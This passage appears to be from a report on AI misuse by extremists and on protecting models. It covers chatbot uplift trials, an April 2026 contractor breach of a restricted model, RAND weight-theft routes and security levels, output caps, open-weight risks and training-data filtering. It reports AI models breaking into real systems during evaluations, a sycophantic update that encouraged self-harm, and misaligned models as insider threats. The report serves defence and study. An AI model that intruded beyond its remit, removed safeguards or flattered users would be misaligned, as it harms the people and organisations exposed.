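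Tech Against Terrorism tried to compare models directly with web search. It ran searches equivalent to its prompts, gathered what a competent person could have found in a similar time, and graded how much the model's answer added. On chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons, 15 of the 27 models gave at least one answer that went beyond the public information. This is good evidence against the claim that chatbots only repeat what a search would find. However, the test compared only texts, and a person with the better text may still fail to act on it.

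*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, February 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of biology tasks. Because the trial assigned AI access at random, it is much better evidence about cause and effect than a collection of plots or a benchmark of answers.

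"No significant difference" means that chance could easily explain the difference the researchers saw, so AI may still have had an effect. Suppose the trial had split its 153 novices into two nearly equal groups, and AI really raised the success rate on some task from 50 to 60 percent. A trial of that size would detect the improvement only about one time in four. The result is strong evidence against a huge effect, such as AI turning most beginners into competent laboratory workers, but a modest effect is still possible and could matter across many attempts.

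Tech Against Terrorism, GAO, and Hong and colleagues can all be right, because they measured different things. Tech Against Terrorism measured whether models supply useful text. GAO tested whether persistent people could collect enough of it for a plan that specialists considered workable, and Hong and colleagues' trial tested whether beginners with AI did better hands-on work. A model could answer nearly every question and give better instructions than a search engine, and beginners using it could still fail at the practical work.

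How much a chatbot can help also depends on the kind of attack. Choosing a time and place is almost entirely a matter of information, so a chatbot could do most of it. Growing microbes takes practice and an eye for what has gone wrong, which are hard to get from text. Weapons designs also have to work when built with real materials. ABC News describes the attempts by people in Yemen to build missiles with Anthropic's model as unsuccessful. Together, the findings suggest that AI currently does more to speed up the planning of simple attacks than to help beginners carry out the most difficult ones.

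That conclusion may not hold for today's models, which are much more capable than the mid-2025 models in the trial. The trial also tested novices, while a trained person who is stuck on one step might gain far more from a good answer. A provider that hosts its model at least has a chance to notice such a person. For subjects where a single successful attack could kill thousands, it would be reckless to wait for a trial to show significant uplift before blocking requests.

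### Restricted release and Claude Mythos Preview

If developers can't make public chatbots refuse harmful requests reliably, they can keep their most dangerous models away from the public. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview, releasing it only to selected organisations. But in April 2026, outsiders reached the model through the computer systems a contractor worked in.

The outsiders came in through systems that already had access to the model, so they did not need to steal the weights or pass the developer's vetting. Vetting can establish that a customer is a real company with a good reason to use a model, but it can't guarantee that every contractor protects its passwords or that every departing employee loses access the same day.

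The risk of an outsider gaining access grows with the number of approved organisations. If each one had a one percent chance per year of letting an outsider in, the chance of at least one failure in a year would be about 40 percent with 50 organisations and about 87 percent with 200. The real figures are unknown and would differ between a bank and a small consultancy, but a developer that widens access has to expect some failures. It can reduce them by checking the security of its customers' contractors, giving each person a separate login, and limiting what each login can do.

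There is still pressure to widen access, because a model that is good at finding security flaws can protect a hospital or a water company as well as attack one. A short list of approved users is easier to secure, but it leaves more of the possible victims to defend themselves without the model. Small organisations are the least likely to be on the list and the least able to pay for other protection.

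Restricted release still gave some protection in the Mythos case, because the general public could not use the model directly and an intruder had to find a way in. Because the model was hosted, Anthropic could close that route once it knew about it. A hosted model can also go offline entirely, as Claude Fable 5 did during its suspension in June 2026. Restricted release can also give defenders time to fix flaws before attackers have a similar model. How much time depends on how soon another developer releases a comparable model with fewer restrictions, and on whether anybody copies the weights first.

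## Can model weights be protected from theft and seizure?

Developers can make model weights very hard for an extremist group to steal, but nobody has yet shown that a company can protect them from the best-resourced states. A provider can shut out intruders who reach a hosted model, as Anthropic could with Mythos in April 2026, but it can't take back a stolen copy of the weights, so it has to stop every attempt to steal them.

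### RAND's scale of attackers and defences

The most widely used framework comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by RAND (2024), whose researchers interviewed 32 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government. It lists 38 ways to steal weights, in nine categories:

- running unauthorised code
- compromising credentials
- undermining the access control system
- bypassing the main security system
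- attacks specific to AI
- difficult forms of access to data or networks
- unauthorised physical access
- attacks through suppliers
- human intelligence, which means working through people

Strength in one category doesn't make up for weakness in another. A company with excellent software security could still lose its weights to a dishonest employee.

RAND also grades attacks by operational capacity, from OC1 to OC5, and defences by security level, from SL1 to SL5. Each security level is meant to stop attacks with the same number. RAND's follow-up study, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), uses the same scale.

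| Attack | People, time and maximum budget | Typical attackers | Matching defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise, several days, $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers | SL1 |
| OC2 | One capable professional, several weeks, $10,000 | Individual professional hackers | SL2 |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, $1 million; or one insider | Leading criminal groups, well-resourced terrorist organisations, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | SL3 |
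| OC4 | 100 specialists, a year, $10 million, plus a state's resources | Many intelligence agencies and state-sponsored groups | SL4 |
| OC5 | 1,000 specialists years ahead of public knowledge, several years, $1 billion, plus a state's resources | The most capable states, in their top-priority operations | SL5 |

The scale rates operations, so the same attacker can appear at more than one level. A skilled criminal gang counts as OC2 when it attacks whoever is easiest to break into, and as OC3 when it spends months on one company. RAND estimates that the leading states can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but only a handful at OC5.

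A lone extremist with no computing background would be at OC1 or below. RAND puts well-resourced terrorist organisations in OC3, but warns that the category is very mixed and that its scores are for the most capable attackers in it. Boko Haram's AI teams were about as large as an OC3 operation, but skill at questioning chatbots is very different from experience of breaking into networks. Most extremist groups would probably fall well short of OC3 on their own.

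RAND makes an exception for insiders, placing them in OC3 even if they have little money or hacking skill, because they already have access. An employee who sympathised with an extremist cause could therefore be more dangerous than its other supporters. The experts RAND consulted disagreed about a lot but generally agreed that insiders were a significant risk.

### How far companies have got

AI companies don't publish their security levels. In *Security*, a talk given in May 2025, Thiergart (2025) estimated that most frontier developers were just finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, that a few might have begun on SL4, and that some were much further behind. RAND's SL2 is not designed to stop insiders, so on this estimate most companies could resist an opportunistic professional but were still building their defences against major criminal groups and their own staff. The estimate is one specialist's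 judgement from a year and a half ago. Companies may have improved a great deal since then, but attackers' AI tools have improved too.

RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably need help from national security agencies. Thiergart now co-leads the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025 that includes security engineers from frontier laboratories. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), the group's first draft standard, came out in March 2026. The group wants companies to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to put SL5 into effect within six months of deciding to. The draft therefore starts with the work that takes longest, such as building secure facilities, getting chip makers to add security features, and setting up a system for vetting staff.

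Under the draft, a company would keep its most sensitive work on a network with no connection to the outside world. The weights would be stored there in "weight enclaves", isolated areas that run only approved software. Researchers elsewhere on the network could send work to the model but could not copy its weights. Each enclave would occupy a single site, and any large transfer between enclaves would have to use encrypted storage devices.

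Some open questions could change the design. Thiergart and colleagues don't know whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help, or whether anyone can secure a long-distance network link against the most capable states. If nobody can, companies might have to give up training one model across several distant sites, or find a very different way to do it.

In August 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology released a draft analysis of AI data-centre security, according to the law firm Wiley's *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026). The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) explains that ordinary data-centre standards may not be enough, because AI data centres hold so much value in one place that they attract capable states and sophisticated insiders.

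SL5 would be easiest to apply to a model that a company uses only for its own research, which is the main case the draft addresses. A commercial model has to answer customers over the internet, and in 2025 Thiergart considered it an open question whether a model could serve anyone at all under SL5. Companies may therefore protect their internal models much better than the ones they sell, even if those are capable enough to be dangerous.

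### Fewer copies and fewer people

Every copy of a model's weights needs protection, so a basic defence is to keep few copies. The two best-known leaks both involved copies that a developer had shared. Meta gave approved researchers its LLaMA model in early 2023, and within about a week somebody had posted the weights online. In January 2024 the French company Mistral confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked one of its models. RAND counts at least one of these cases, and arguably both, as the irreversible leak of one of the most capable models of its time. Both models are far behind today's, but the cases show that weights can leak without anyone breaking into the developer's own systems.

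RAND's recommendations for SL2 include storing weights only on servers and tracking every copy. At SL3, even authorised staff would use the weights only through software that makes copying difficult. A researcher can then test or adjust a model without handling the file. This restriction also helps against outsiders, since an intruder who takes over an employee's account can do only what the employee could.

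RAND's experts disagreed about how many people should have access to model weights. Some thought weights could not be secure unless a company cut the number to the low tens, while others considered this unnecessary or unworkable. Better software can reduce the conflict between security and research by letting many people use a model through a restricted interface while very few have access to the weights themselves.

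Companies also need controls on the few people who have access. The SL5 draft would require continuous monitoring, approval by two people for critical operations, and background checks that get stricter as a person's access increases. Two-person approval is particularly useful against an extremist sympathiser, who would have to find a colleague with the same views or deceive one. Background checks are less effective against someone who has never broken a law or voiced an extreme opinion, and intrusive monitoring can drive away good staff.

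An arrest in October 2026 showed how hard it can be to control insiders. TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested* (October 2026) reports that police arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in a conference room used by executives. OpenAI said it had seen no sign that anyone had accessed model weights, and the engineer pleaded not guilty. A recording of a meeting could reveal plans or research ideas, though it can't capture a file as large as a set of weights.

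That same month, the security startup Cathedral said its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours. According to eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (October 2026), the agents reached salary records and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but no weights, source code or conversations. It also said Cathedral had overstated the risk. The weights may have been safe because Anthropic keeps them well apart from its business systems, or because Cathedral's agents never tried to reach them. News reports can easily blur the difference between a break-in at an AI company and the theft of a model.

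RAND also recommends several layers of security that don't depend on each other: two at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. If each layer missed one attack in five and the layers were fully independent, two layers would miss one attack in 25, and eight would miss about one in 400,000. Real layers are rarely that independent, because a trusted administrator or a shared supplier may affect several at once. If one person can switch off all eight layers, they give little more protection from that person than a single layer would.

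### Encryption in use

Companies routinely encrypt files in storage and while sending them over a network. But a computer normally has to decrypt the weights to run the model, so anyone who fully controls the computer at that moment might be able to read them. Confidential computing decrypts the weights only inside a protected part of the hardware, which is meant to stop even the machine's operator from reading them.

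RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed in 2024 that this was a strategic next step, although the technology was not ready for everyday use. Two years later, Thiergart and colleagues still found that commercial AI chips did not meet all the requirements of SL5. Chip makers need years to add security features, so AI companies have to request them well in advance.

Encryption may not stop an intruder who takes over an account that is allowed to export the weights, because the system is designed to decrypt and release them for authorised requests. Encryption therefore works best together with restricted software, few authorised people and a limit on how much data can leave.

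### A limit on outgoing data

A model's weights are much larger than the answers it gives, so a defender can help protect the weights by capping how much data may leave the place where they are stored.

Suppose a model's weights take up 1,000 gigabytes and the hardware limits outgoing data to 1 gigabyte a day. An intruder who used the full allowance every day would need 1,000 days, or about two years and nine months, to copy them all through that connection. By then the company would have had many chances to notice, and the model would probably be out of date. If open-weight models keep trailing the leading closed ones by less than a year, the intruder could download a comparable open model long before the theft was complete.

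The cap works even if every alarm fails, because it doesn't depend on anyone noticing the theft. The SL5 draft calls for hardware to enforce it, so that an intruder who has taken over the software can't raise the limit.

A cap of one gigabyte of outgoing data a day is ample for internal research. At about six bytes per English word, it allows roughly 170 million words a day, or 170,000 for each of 1,000 researchers. A popular chatbot that sent 1,000 words a day to each of 100 million people would need about 600 gigabytes a day for the answers alone. A single cap high enough for that service would let a thief send out a full copy of the weights in less than two days.

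This may help explain why RAND's experts argued so heatedly about output limits. Some considered them an extremely useful defence that did little harm to legitimate users, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to those users. Each view fits some kinds of model. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the method assumes the weights are much larger than the output a company needs to send out, and that the company needs other controls if they aren't. A company could divide a popular service among many sites, each with a tight cap, but it would then have many more copies of the weights to guard.

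The cap also leaves several other dangers:

- It limits only the connection it is installed on. It does nothing about a second copy kept elsewhere, or about storage devices that somebody carries out of the building.
- A smaller model gets less protection from the same cap. A 20-gigabyte model could leave in 20 days.
- Distillation doesn't need the weights at all. It uses only the model's answers, and each of those looks like normal output.
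- A harmful answer may be only a few kilobytes long. A cap would not have hindered Boko Haram's teams, who used ordinary accounts.

Research know-how can also be small enough to get past any practical cap on outgoing data. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues studied how to protect "algorithmic insights", the techniques that make AI systems better or cheaper to build. They found 44 ways to steal such insights. Some insights fit into a few sentences, so an employee can give one away in a conversation, and the specialists they consulted worried most about leaks through people.

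Know-how is much less useful than weights to an extremist group, though, because applying a new training method takes computing power, data and engineers. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a thief without those resources could still sell the method to somebody who had them. Extremists could make money this way, but they would be more likely to strengthen another country's AI programme than to build a frontier model themselves.

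### AI systems as intruders

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026), models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations that summer, mostly by basic means.

These incidents matter for weight security in two ways. An AI agent that broke into a company hosting other organisations' models could expose those models. The agents a developer runs on its own network, close to the weights, may also be capable of breaking into systems. The SL5 draft describes a misaligned or compromised model as a distinct kind of insider threat. It does not yet include measures specific to this threat, but says defences against states would cover much of it.

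The UK AI Security Institute has measured how fast these abilities are growing by having models attack simulated company networks. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an attack on a small, weakly defended network. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, describes a much harder test on a network that had stronger security and no way in deliberately left by its designers. Both OpenAI models compromised it without human help in every run they completed, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

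Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts to hack a network, the fastest in a little over five hours. This result implies, with 95 percent confidence, that its true success rate on that network is above about 78 percent. But the institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models a head start. A real company may have a security team that notices the intrusion during those five hours. An attacker, though, can choose among many companies and try again after a failure.

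*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an independent evaluation by the security company Irregular, reports that the model could consistently find and exploit serious flaws in a range of targets but did not succeed against fully hardened ones. The model scored 52 percent on evasion tasks, almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's 51 percent. That is somewhat reassuring about theft, since an intruder copying a very large file through a restricted connection must stay unnoticed for a long time.

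Even so, the institute said its own result supported OpenAI's decision to rate both Astra models "Critical", the top level of OpenAI's cyber risk scale. A model qualifies for that rating if, for example, it can independently create working attacks on many well-protected critical systems, using flaws their makers don't yet know about.

### Whether AI moves weaker attackers up the scale

In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo warns that AI models will increasingly empower attackers with few resources. RAND's definitions help show how much more capable these attackers could become, because the definitions combine several factors that AI affects very differently.

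AI can replace some labour and expertise. An OC3 operation takes ten experienced professionals several months, and much of their work is searching for flaws, writing software and sorting through what they find. Agents can do a lot of that, as the sharp rise in the South Korean data-theft ring's break-ins suggests. GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run on the institute's network cost far less in computing than the $1,000 budget RAND assigns to an amateur. A skilled individual at OC2 could therefore come much closer to OC3, at least for the parts of an attack that take place on a computer.

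AI contributes less to the rest of the scale. It can't give a private group a state's legal powers, its access to communications networks, or the relationships an intelligence agency has built over decades. In 2024, RAND judged that eight of its 38 routes were probably infeasible for anyone below OC4, although some may have become easier since. An extremist with an excellent AI agent might match a criminal gang online but still be far less capable than a major intelligence agency.

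*UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026. The agency said AI was making attackers faster, more persistent and able to hit more targets, but that they were exploiting old weaknesses and their tools gave the typical attacker no new capability. It blamed the rise partly on cheap open-weight models and illegal resellers of access to hosted ones. These are also the kinds of access an extremist group could most easily get.

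Three weeks earlier, officials had said that a surge in newly discovered software flaws had not yet led to a matching rise in attacks exploiting them (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Both statements can be true, because attackers may use AI more often without yet exploiting most of the flaws it has helped to uncover. Defenders have also used AI, and one major software project fixed more than 1,000 flaws in one month.

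It is uncertain whether AI helps attackers or defenders more. Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, thinks it currently helps attackers more, because defenders can't yet use it as freely. Frontier developers have an unusual advantage because they can use their newest model to look for flaws in their own systems before anyone else has it. They also have defences that don't depend on outwitting an intruder, such as a hardware cap that limits outgoing data to 1 gigabyte a day.

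A company may need a higher security level against the same people if AI makes them more capable. SL2 might once have stopped a skilled lone attacker, but if AI raises that attacker to OC3, the company needs SL3. Companies still moving from SL2 to SL3 in 2025 had little security margin if attackers improved in this way.

### Seizing a data centre

RAND's category of physical attacks includes armed break-ins and military takeovers. In either case, the attackers would control the building and the machines, but they would not necessarily have a working model.

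An armed group that seized a data centre might find the weights encrypted, with the keys under someone else's control. The SL5 draft calls for chips that detect tampering and may respond by erasing sensitive data. The attackers would also need electricity, cooling and people who understood the system. A frontier model may run across many connected chips, so a few stolen computers might not be enough to run it. Unlike a hacker, the group couldn't hide its location, so the authorities could cut the power and surround the building. The company could also disconnect the site from its other systems.

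Attackers could get usable weights from a weakly protected site, so good security has to assume that a fence and guards may fail. Encryption, separately held keys and tamper protection are meant to give the company time while the police or army deal with the intruders. How long these measures would delay a prepared force is uncertain, because a real test would require an attack on a well-protected site.

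A government or occupying army would be in a much stronger position than a terrorist group because it could hold the site for months, keep the power on, bring in specialists, and order local staff to cooperate. RAND warns that weights are significantly harder to protect in countries whose intelligence services use force or hacking on their own territory. Locks and encryption can reduce the danger of seizure, but companies can remove it by keeping their most capable models out of places where the government might seize them or might fall to an armed movement.

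Bombs or drones can destroy expensive equipment in a data centre and interrupt the services that depend on it, but they don't give the attacker a model. Such damage might be enough for extremists who want publicity or disruption. Reports of these attacks are good evidence that data centres can be military or terrorist targets, but not that anyone could capture a working model from one. Keeping backup copies of a model in other places makes it easier to recover from an attack, but each copy could also be stolen.

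### Theft by a state, then transfer

States are the attackers most able to steal well-protected weights, so an extremist group's most realistic way to get a closely guarded model might be from a state that stole the weights and then sold them, gave them away or lost them. No such transfer to an armed group is publicly known. But many of RAND's experts said that the vast majority of the most advanced state attacks they knew of had never become public, so the lack of known cases is weak evidence that no state has stolen any weights.

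A state that had stolen a frontier model would have strong reasons to keep it to itself. The model would be most valuable while few others had it, and a group that received a copy could pass it on or use it against the state. Investigators might also trace an attack back to the state. Similar concerns have not stopped governments from arming militias, as Iran has armed the Houthis and Hezbollah. But weights, unlike missiles, can be copied and reused, so a state that gave them away would lose control of how many copies existed.

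The state would usually do better to run the model itself and give its allies the answers than to hand over the weights. It would then have the same control over them as a commercial provider has over its customers, and they would not need their own hardware. For the victims, this could be nearly as dangerous as a transfer of the weights, although one organisation would still be able to stop it.

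A state that steals a model may be more likely to let extremists get it by accident than to give it to them deliberately. The developer's security no longer protects the stolen copy, and the state may guard it less carefully. Military units, contractors and research institutes might all want to use it. A corrupt official could sell it, or criminals could steal it from a badly protected office. Protecting a model from states therefore also helps protect it from extremists, even though very few extremists could carry out the original theft.

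The danger from a stolen model shrinks somewhat over time, because the model loses much of its advantage as newer ones appear. If it takes two years to reach an extremist group, the group may already have a free open-weight model that is just as good. The danger is greatest if the group gets the stolen model quickly, or if the model has a dangerous ability that developers of open-weight models have deliberately left out.

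## What can still be controlled once weights are public?

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can take them back. Some control remains over the hardware, companies and websites that people use to run and share the model, but this control weakens as smaller models improve. Researchers are therefore trying to keep dangerous knowledge out of models before release.

Once developers publish model weights, most attackers have no need to steal a model because they can download one. Stealing a leading closed model would put someone perhaps a few months ahead of people who waited for a comparable open one. That lead might matter a great deal to a rival state, but much less to an extremist group.

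### Why nobody can recall a published model

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month.

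Deleting a model from the site where it first appeared stops only new downloads from that site. Existing copies still work, and their owners can pass them on. The developer cannot repair those copies. It can only publish a better version and hope that people switch, but an attacker who prefers the old version can keep it.

Once a model's weights are public, the developer can't see who is using it or for what, and people who have the weights can remove the safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* calls the resulting risk of misuse "persistent and irreversible" for models with dangerous abilities.

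A licence can forbid harmful uses, which may deter a company that fears a lawsuit but won't deter someone who is already planning a murder. Licences are also difficult to enforce. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that Meta's open-weight models were used for Chinese military purposes despite an explicit prohibition.

### Kimi K3

The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 as a hosted model on 16 July 2026 and published its weights on 27 July. Lv (2026) reports in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* that the model has 2.8 trillion parameters and that anyone may download, modify and fine-tune it. The download is 1.56 terabytes, according to Willison (2026) in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*. That is nearly a hundred times the memory of a 16-gigabyte laptop.

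Four days before the weights came out, the British institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which found the model significantly weaker at hacking than the leading closed models. On a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, Kimi K3 scored 32 percent, against 24 percent for GLM-5.2, previously the strongest open-weight model at hacking. The leading American models averaged 76.2 percent, according to the news site Forkast. They achieved the most severe outcome, the ability to run any code on the target, in an average of 20 of the 41 tasks, while Kimi K3 achieved it in none.

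The evaluators also had the models carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the most capable American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of its ten attempts, and the two best closed models completed it in six and seven of their ten.

Kimi K3 succeeded in one of ten attempts, which is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from below 1 percent to about 45 percent, so the test doesn't show how reliable the model is. It does show that an open-weight model can sometimes break into a small, weakly defended network by itself once somebody gives it a foothold. The simulated network had no active defenders and, unlike a real company's network, was deliberately built with a path for the attack.

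The evaluators switched off the American models' outside safeguards to measure their full abilities, but the public versions have those safeguards on. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. The models therefore differ less in what they would do for an attacker than in what they can do, and an attacker might prefer a weaker model that cooperates to a stronger one that refuses.

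UK AISI and CAISI describe their results as preliminary. Their tests covered only hacking, so they provide no evidence about biological weapons or planning an attack on a crowd. Tech Against Terrorism's benchmark, which did cover terrorist planning, found that open-weight models were not always less safe than closed ones.

### How far open models trail closed ones

The best open-weight model is about three months behind the best closed ones, according to the newest estimate, from 3 December 2026. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) finds the first day a publicly available closed model reached an open model's score on a general index of ability. Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot's successor to Kimi K3, matched a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

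This kind of estimate depends heavily on when it is made. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. The lag has grown by a day every day since, and will keep growing until somebody publishes a better open model.

Open models are further behind in hacking. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an October 2026 analysis for the research organisation Epoch AI, Barry estimated the gap at six to seven months, based on GLM-5.3, the strongest open-weight model in the comparison. In July, UK AISI had estimated a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. The two organisations used different tests, so Epoch's later figure is not evidence that the gap has widened again.

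Some of the estimates may make open models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models lag by four to six months on tests with public questions, but by eight to ten months on tests with private ones. One plausible explanation is that developers train, deliberately or not, on material that resembles the public questions. Raschka acknowledges that the true gap also depends on models that companies have built but not released.

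For hacking, the lag between the best closed models and open-weight ones can reasonably be estimated at about half a year. UK AISI regards this lag as time for defenders to prepare, using the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before similar abilities become available without the same safeguards. A software company that can update its product overnight may need only part of that time, while a hospital with old equipment may need several times as long.

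### Hardware, providers and hosting sites

Hardware is the main obstacle to misusing the largest open models. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that running and fine-tuning these models takes so much computing power and expertise that the risk is concentrated among well-resourced actors. The framework is a joint project of Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, and Z.AI, which makes the GLM models and has a commercial interest in open release. The point about hardware is still sound, because a lone extremist can download Kimi K3 but has no machine at home that could run it properly.

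That protection does not last, because developers keep fitting more ability into smaller models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports an August 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer graphics cards match the performance of frontier models within a year. If this still holds, an ability that first appears in a hosted model in January could be in a very large open model by the summer, and in one that runs on a home computer by the following January. Small models may do better on benchmarks than on long, difficult tasks, so the delay could be longer for the most dangerous uses. Running a small model also takes much less skill than running one spread over many machines.

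People who lack the hardware to run a model can use an inference provider, a company that runs models, often open-weight ones, on its own servers for customers. These providers can use the same identity checks, filters and account bans as the developer of a hosted model, which restores much of the control lost when the weights were published. They can also stop offering a hazardous model, which makes it much harder for most people to reach, even though copies remain.

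Many inference providers in different countries can offer an open model, whereas a closed model's developer alone decides who may use it. An attacker needs only one careless provider. Strict providers may also lose honest customers to cheaper or less intrusive rivals, which weakens their incentive to be strict. Companies that rent out only computing power have even less control, because they know who is paying but usually not what the customer's model is doing. As smaller models improve, more people will be able to run capable ones on their own computers, without any of these companies. Controls built into chips would miss these people too if they covered only the large machines in data centres.

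Websites that host models for download can also limit their spread. The largest, Hugging Face, had more than 200,000 text-generation models in July 2025, according to Özcan and colleagues. Such sites can ban models made for harmful purposes, remove them when somebody reports them, and require users to identify themselves before downloading. These rules make a dangerous model harder to find, especially for someone with no contacts, but do not affect copies elsewhere. Smaller models are easier to pass on, because a file of a few gigabytes can be shared as easily as a film, while few people can conveniently store and share 1.56 terabytes.

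Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. This has happened even though possessing or distributing such material is a crime in many countries and websites have strong reasons to exclude the tools for making it. If those laws and incentives have not been enough, hosting rules are unlikely to keep a small, capable language model away from a determined extremist.

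### Filtering the training data

Refusal training teaches a model to withhold some of the information it has learned. Developers can also try to prevent a model from learning dangerous information by filtering it out of the training data. If this works, it should be harder to undo than refusal training, because an attacker would have to train the model on the missing information.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) ran the most detailed public test of filtering training data in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on the same general collection of text, with and without material related to biological threats. In the two-stage version of their filter, software first checked documents for suspicious terms, and about 91 percent passed. A small AI model then read the rest and decided which to remove. The filtering used less than 1 percent as much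 computing power as the training.

Filtering greatly reduced the models' knowledge of the target subject. On the stricter of two question formats, they scored no better than guessing. The researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. The reduction held through up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of related text, more than ten times what safeguards added after training had withstood. Further training on unrelated text did not restore the knowledge either, which matters because businesses routinely fine-tune models for harmless reasons.

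These results come from questions that tested knowledge as a proxy for biological risk, not the ability to make a weapon. A filtered model could also still use dangerous information that somebody gave it. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find that information could use it without the model, so the uplift would often be small, though a model might still help explain it. Adding a second defence, which disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful subjects, reduced this weakness, but no defence they tried withstood their hardest combined test. Kimi K3 is also about 400 times larger than the models they tested.

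After reviewing several studies, Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering training data can work well when developers remove a whole scientific field, but not when they target very narrow topics or general tendencies, such as a willingness to answer harmful requests. One attempt to filter the data for gpt-oss had little effect, which suggests that results depend on how the filtering is done. Filtering would do almost nothing to stop a model from helping to plan a simple attack, because such planning relies on everyday knowledge of buildings, timetables and crowds that any useful model needs.

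Hacking is a difficult case because attackers and defenders need many of the same skills. Before publishing Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot found that the model had become better at exploiting software flaws as a by-product of broader training, so it removed security-related data from the later stages and kept the general coding tasks. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes a rare comparison with and without this filter. On the company's own test, a version trained with that data solved 90.5 percent of the tasks, and the released version solved 81 percent.

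*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 had scored 33.3 percent on the same test, so the filter prevented only about a sixth of the increase. One likely reason is that Kimi K3.1 Pro was built by further training Kimi K3 and inherited that model's knowledge, whereas O'Brien and colleagues trained from scratch. Another is that learning to write and repair complicated software also teaches a model a good deal about breaking it. By Moonshot's count, another company's open model scored 85.7 percent, so even a much larger reduction in Kimi K3.1 Pro's score would have left attackers with an alternative.

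*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites an experiment by Rathi and Radford in which filtering the training data reduced the unwanted ability more in larger models. But the largest model had only 1.8 billion parameters, and Casper and colleagues consider it unclear whether big models, which can learn more from each example, need more thorough filtering. A very large model might learn from a few missed documents what a small one would need hundreds to learn.

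The protein study also describes an alternative that confines the dangerous knowledge to a small part of the model during training. The developer can then delete that part before publication and keep a complete version for trusted users, such as vaccine researchers. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) achieves a similar result by filtering individual tokens instead of whole documents. It finds that a developer could add the missing material back fairly efficiently, but that an adversary would still need considerable resources to do so. Either approach could reduce the harm that filtering does to legitimate science, though the complete version would need the same protection as any other closed model.

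Filtering is also hard to get right. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls it a powerful way to limit dangerous knowledge but warns that experiments are expensive, error-prone and slow. A developer may discover a mistake in the filter only after a long training run, and might then have to start again.

### Tamper-resistant training

Some researchers work on the training method instead of the data. Tamper-resistant training tries to make a model's safeguards hard to undo through later changes to its weights. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) observes that most such work tries to preserve a model's refusals or general good behaviour. The paper's method aims instead to stop a released model from learning one chosen ability later, while leaving it useful for everything else. This would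 address a gap in data filtering, which removes knowledge but doesn't prevent somebody from teaching it to the model afterwards.

Nobody should expect permanent protection from this research. Casper and colleagues argue that enough further training can undo any model's safeguards, so the practical aim is to make harmful changes sufficiently difficult. Delay helps less here than it does with a safe, because a burglar may be caught while drilling, whereas someone with a downloaded model can work in private for as long as their money and patience last. Only one person has to succeed if they then share the altered model.

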